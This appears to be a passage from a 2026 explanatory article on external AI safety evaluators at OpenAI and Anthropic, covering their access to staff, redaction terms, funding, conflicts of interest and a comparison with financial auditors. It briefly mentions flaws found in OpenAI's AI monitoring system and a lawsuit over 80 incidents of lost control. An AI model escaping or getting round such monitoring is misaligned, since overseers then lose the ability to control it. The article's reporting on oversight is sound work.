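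Critics focused on assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff message one another. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

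How much could such a rule matter? Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each has an independent 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator who can talk to them freely. The chance that the evaluator hears about it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If the evaluator can talk freely to only three employees, the chance that at least one of them speaks falls to 49%. If fear of dismissal also cuts each employee's chance of speaking from 20% to 3%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 9%.

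OpenAI also has some control over how Apollo uses what it hears. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a safety test, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer had said. A rule against publishing unverified remarks is reasonable, since engineers can be wrong, but it also gives the company a chance to respond to an allegation before any outsider makes it public.

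Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are clearly better than those of OpenAI's earlier trial, in July and August, with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report from that trial, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

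| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluators can reach | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | The public got only a summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Internal systems and staff, apart from a few excluded subjects | Anthropic can redact set categories, and METR can dispute this in public |
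| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Selected models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can prove it |

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that its client has tried to buy is still an odd choice of evaluator for anyone worried about the first condition in the researchers' letter.

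Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the evaluators need permission to talk to most OpenAI staff, a restriction few employees face. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mowshowitz agreed that the programme falls short of the pledge, but welcomed the four credible evaluators and useful investigations. He also noted that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the pledge. The company instead linked the programme to the White House Accord, under which it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

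The corporate account predicts that companies will drop evaluators who cause trouble, so METR should have been among the first dropped after it showed the public how serious the Hugging Face attack was. Instead, OpenAI invited it back. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because California sued OpenAI in the same week the invitation was announced, over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control. Dropping the best-known evaluator then would have looked very bad. A better test will be a case where a company can refuse an evaluator without the public noticing.

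### Where the money comes from

In August METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Commitments can cover several years, so METR's annual income hasn't necessarily grown fivefold, but the change is large. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still telling donors that each of its main programmes could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026.

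Commercial evaluators are also growing. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has gone from eight employees to about 30 this year. Accenture and Anthropic are operating on a much larger scale. If Anthropic spreads its $1 billion evenly over five years, it will spend $200 million a year on evaluation capacity, nearly 15 times the contributions METR received in 2024.

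METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access to models and tokens, the units in which companies charge for using them. It also says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, object that METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's stated policy answers part of this objection by ruling out the most direct kind of payment, but it doesn't cover money from investors. Personal ties are even harder to avoid because so few people can do the work.

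Apollo Research has rules for some of these conflicts. It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. But these rules don't address Apollo's own need for companies to invite it back. Apollo had explained the danger of that dependence when it argued that regulators, not developers, should choose the auditors. In 2026 it accepted a developer's invitation, presumably because no regulator was offering one.

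Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the question for an auditor is whether business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for three more years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, publishing costs the evaluator

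0.3 × $15 million = $4.5 million

on average. Nobody has to threaten anyone for this to influence how an evaluator words a conclusion. If several developers paid into a common fund, and somebody else assigned the evaluators, the expected cost would be close to zero. Anthropic's own preference for shared or government funding would therefore remove a pressure that its contract with Accenture creates.

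A nonprofit such as METR, which takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, doesn't have to weigh the loss of their payments, but it still has to weigh the loss of access. If Anthropic stopped letting METR study its models, METR's donors could not replace that access.

### What financial auditors have that evaluators lack

Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts. Investors mostly accept this, but they became much less willing to accept it after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been selling it consulting services. The following year the US Congress banned auditors from selling many such services to the public companies they audit, put a committee of each company's independent directors in charge of hiring its auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

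Under rules like those for financial auditors, Accenture could hardly evaluate a company with which it runs a joint business group. METR would meet such rules more easily. But the comparison also makes Anthropic's redactions look less unusual, since financial auditors don't publish their evidence either. Readers of a company's accounts see a short opinion and trust that the auditor examined the records properly. They can rely on more than the auditor's good character, because auditors work to common standards, need a licence, undergo inspections, and can be sued by investors who relied on a careless opinion. Readers of METR's November report had to rely mainly on METR's reputation.

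Anthropic prefers to compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is accurate about what the evaluators see from day to day but not about who sends them. Unlike an AI company, a bank can't choose its examiners, negotiate which staff they may interview, or decline to have any in a given year.

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a policy nonprofit that wants governments to license evaluators and that helped draft the FRONTIER Act. He thinks that without government oversight, evaluators will depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" to keep their favour. In September California enacted two laws, one creating a framework for independent verifiers and the other a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic had backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Newsom signed them.
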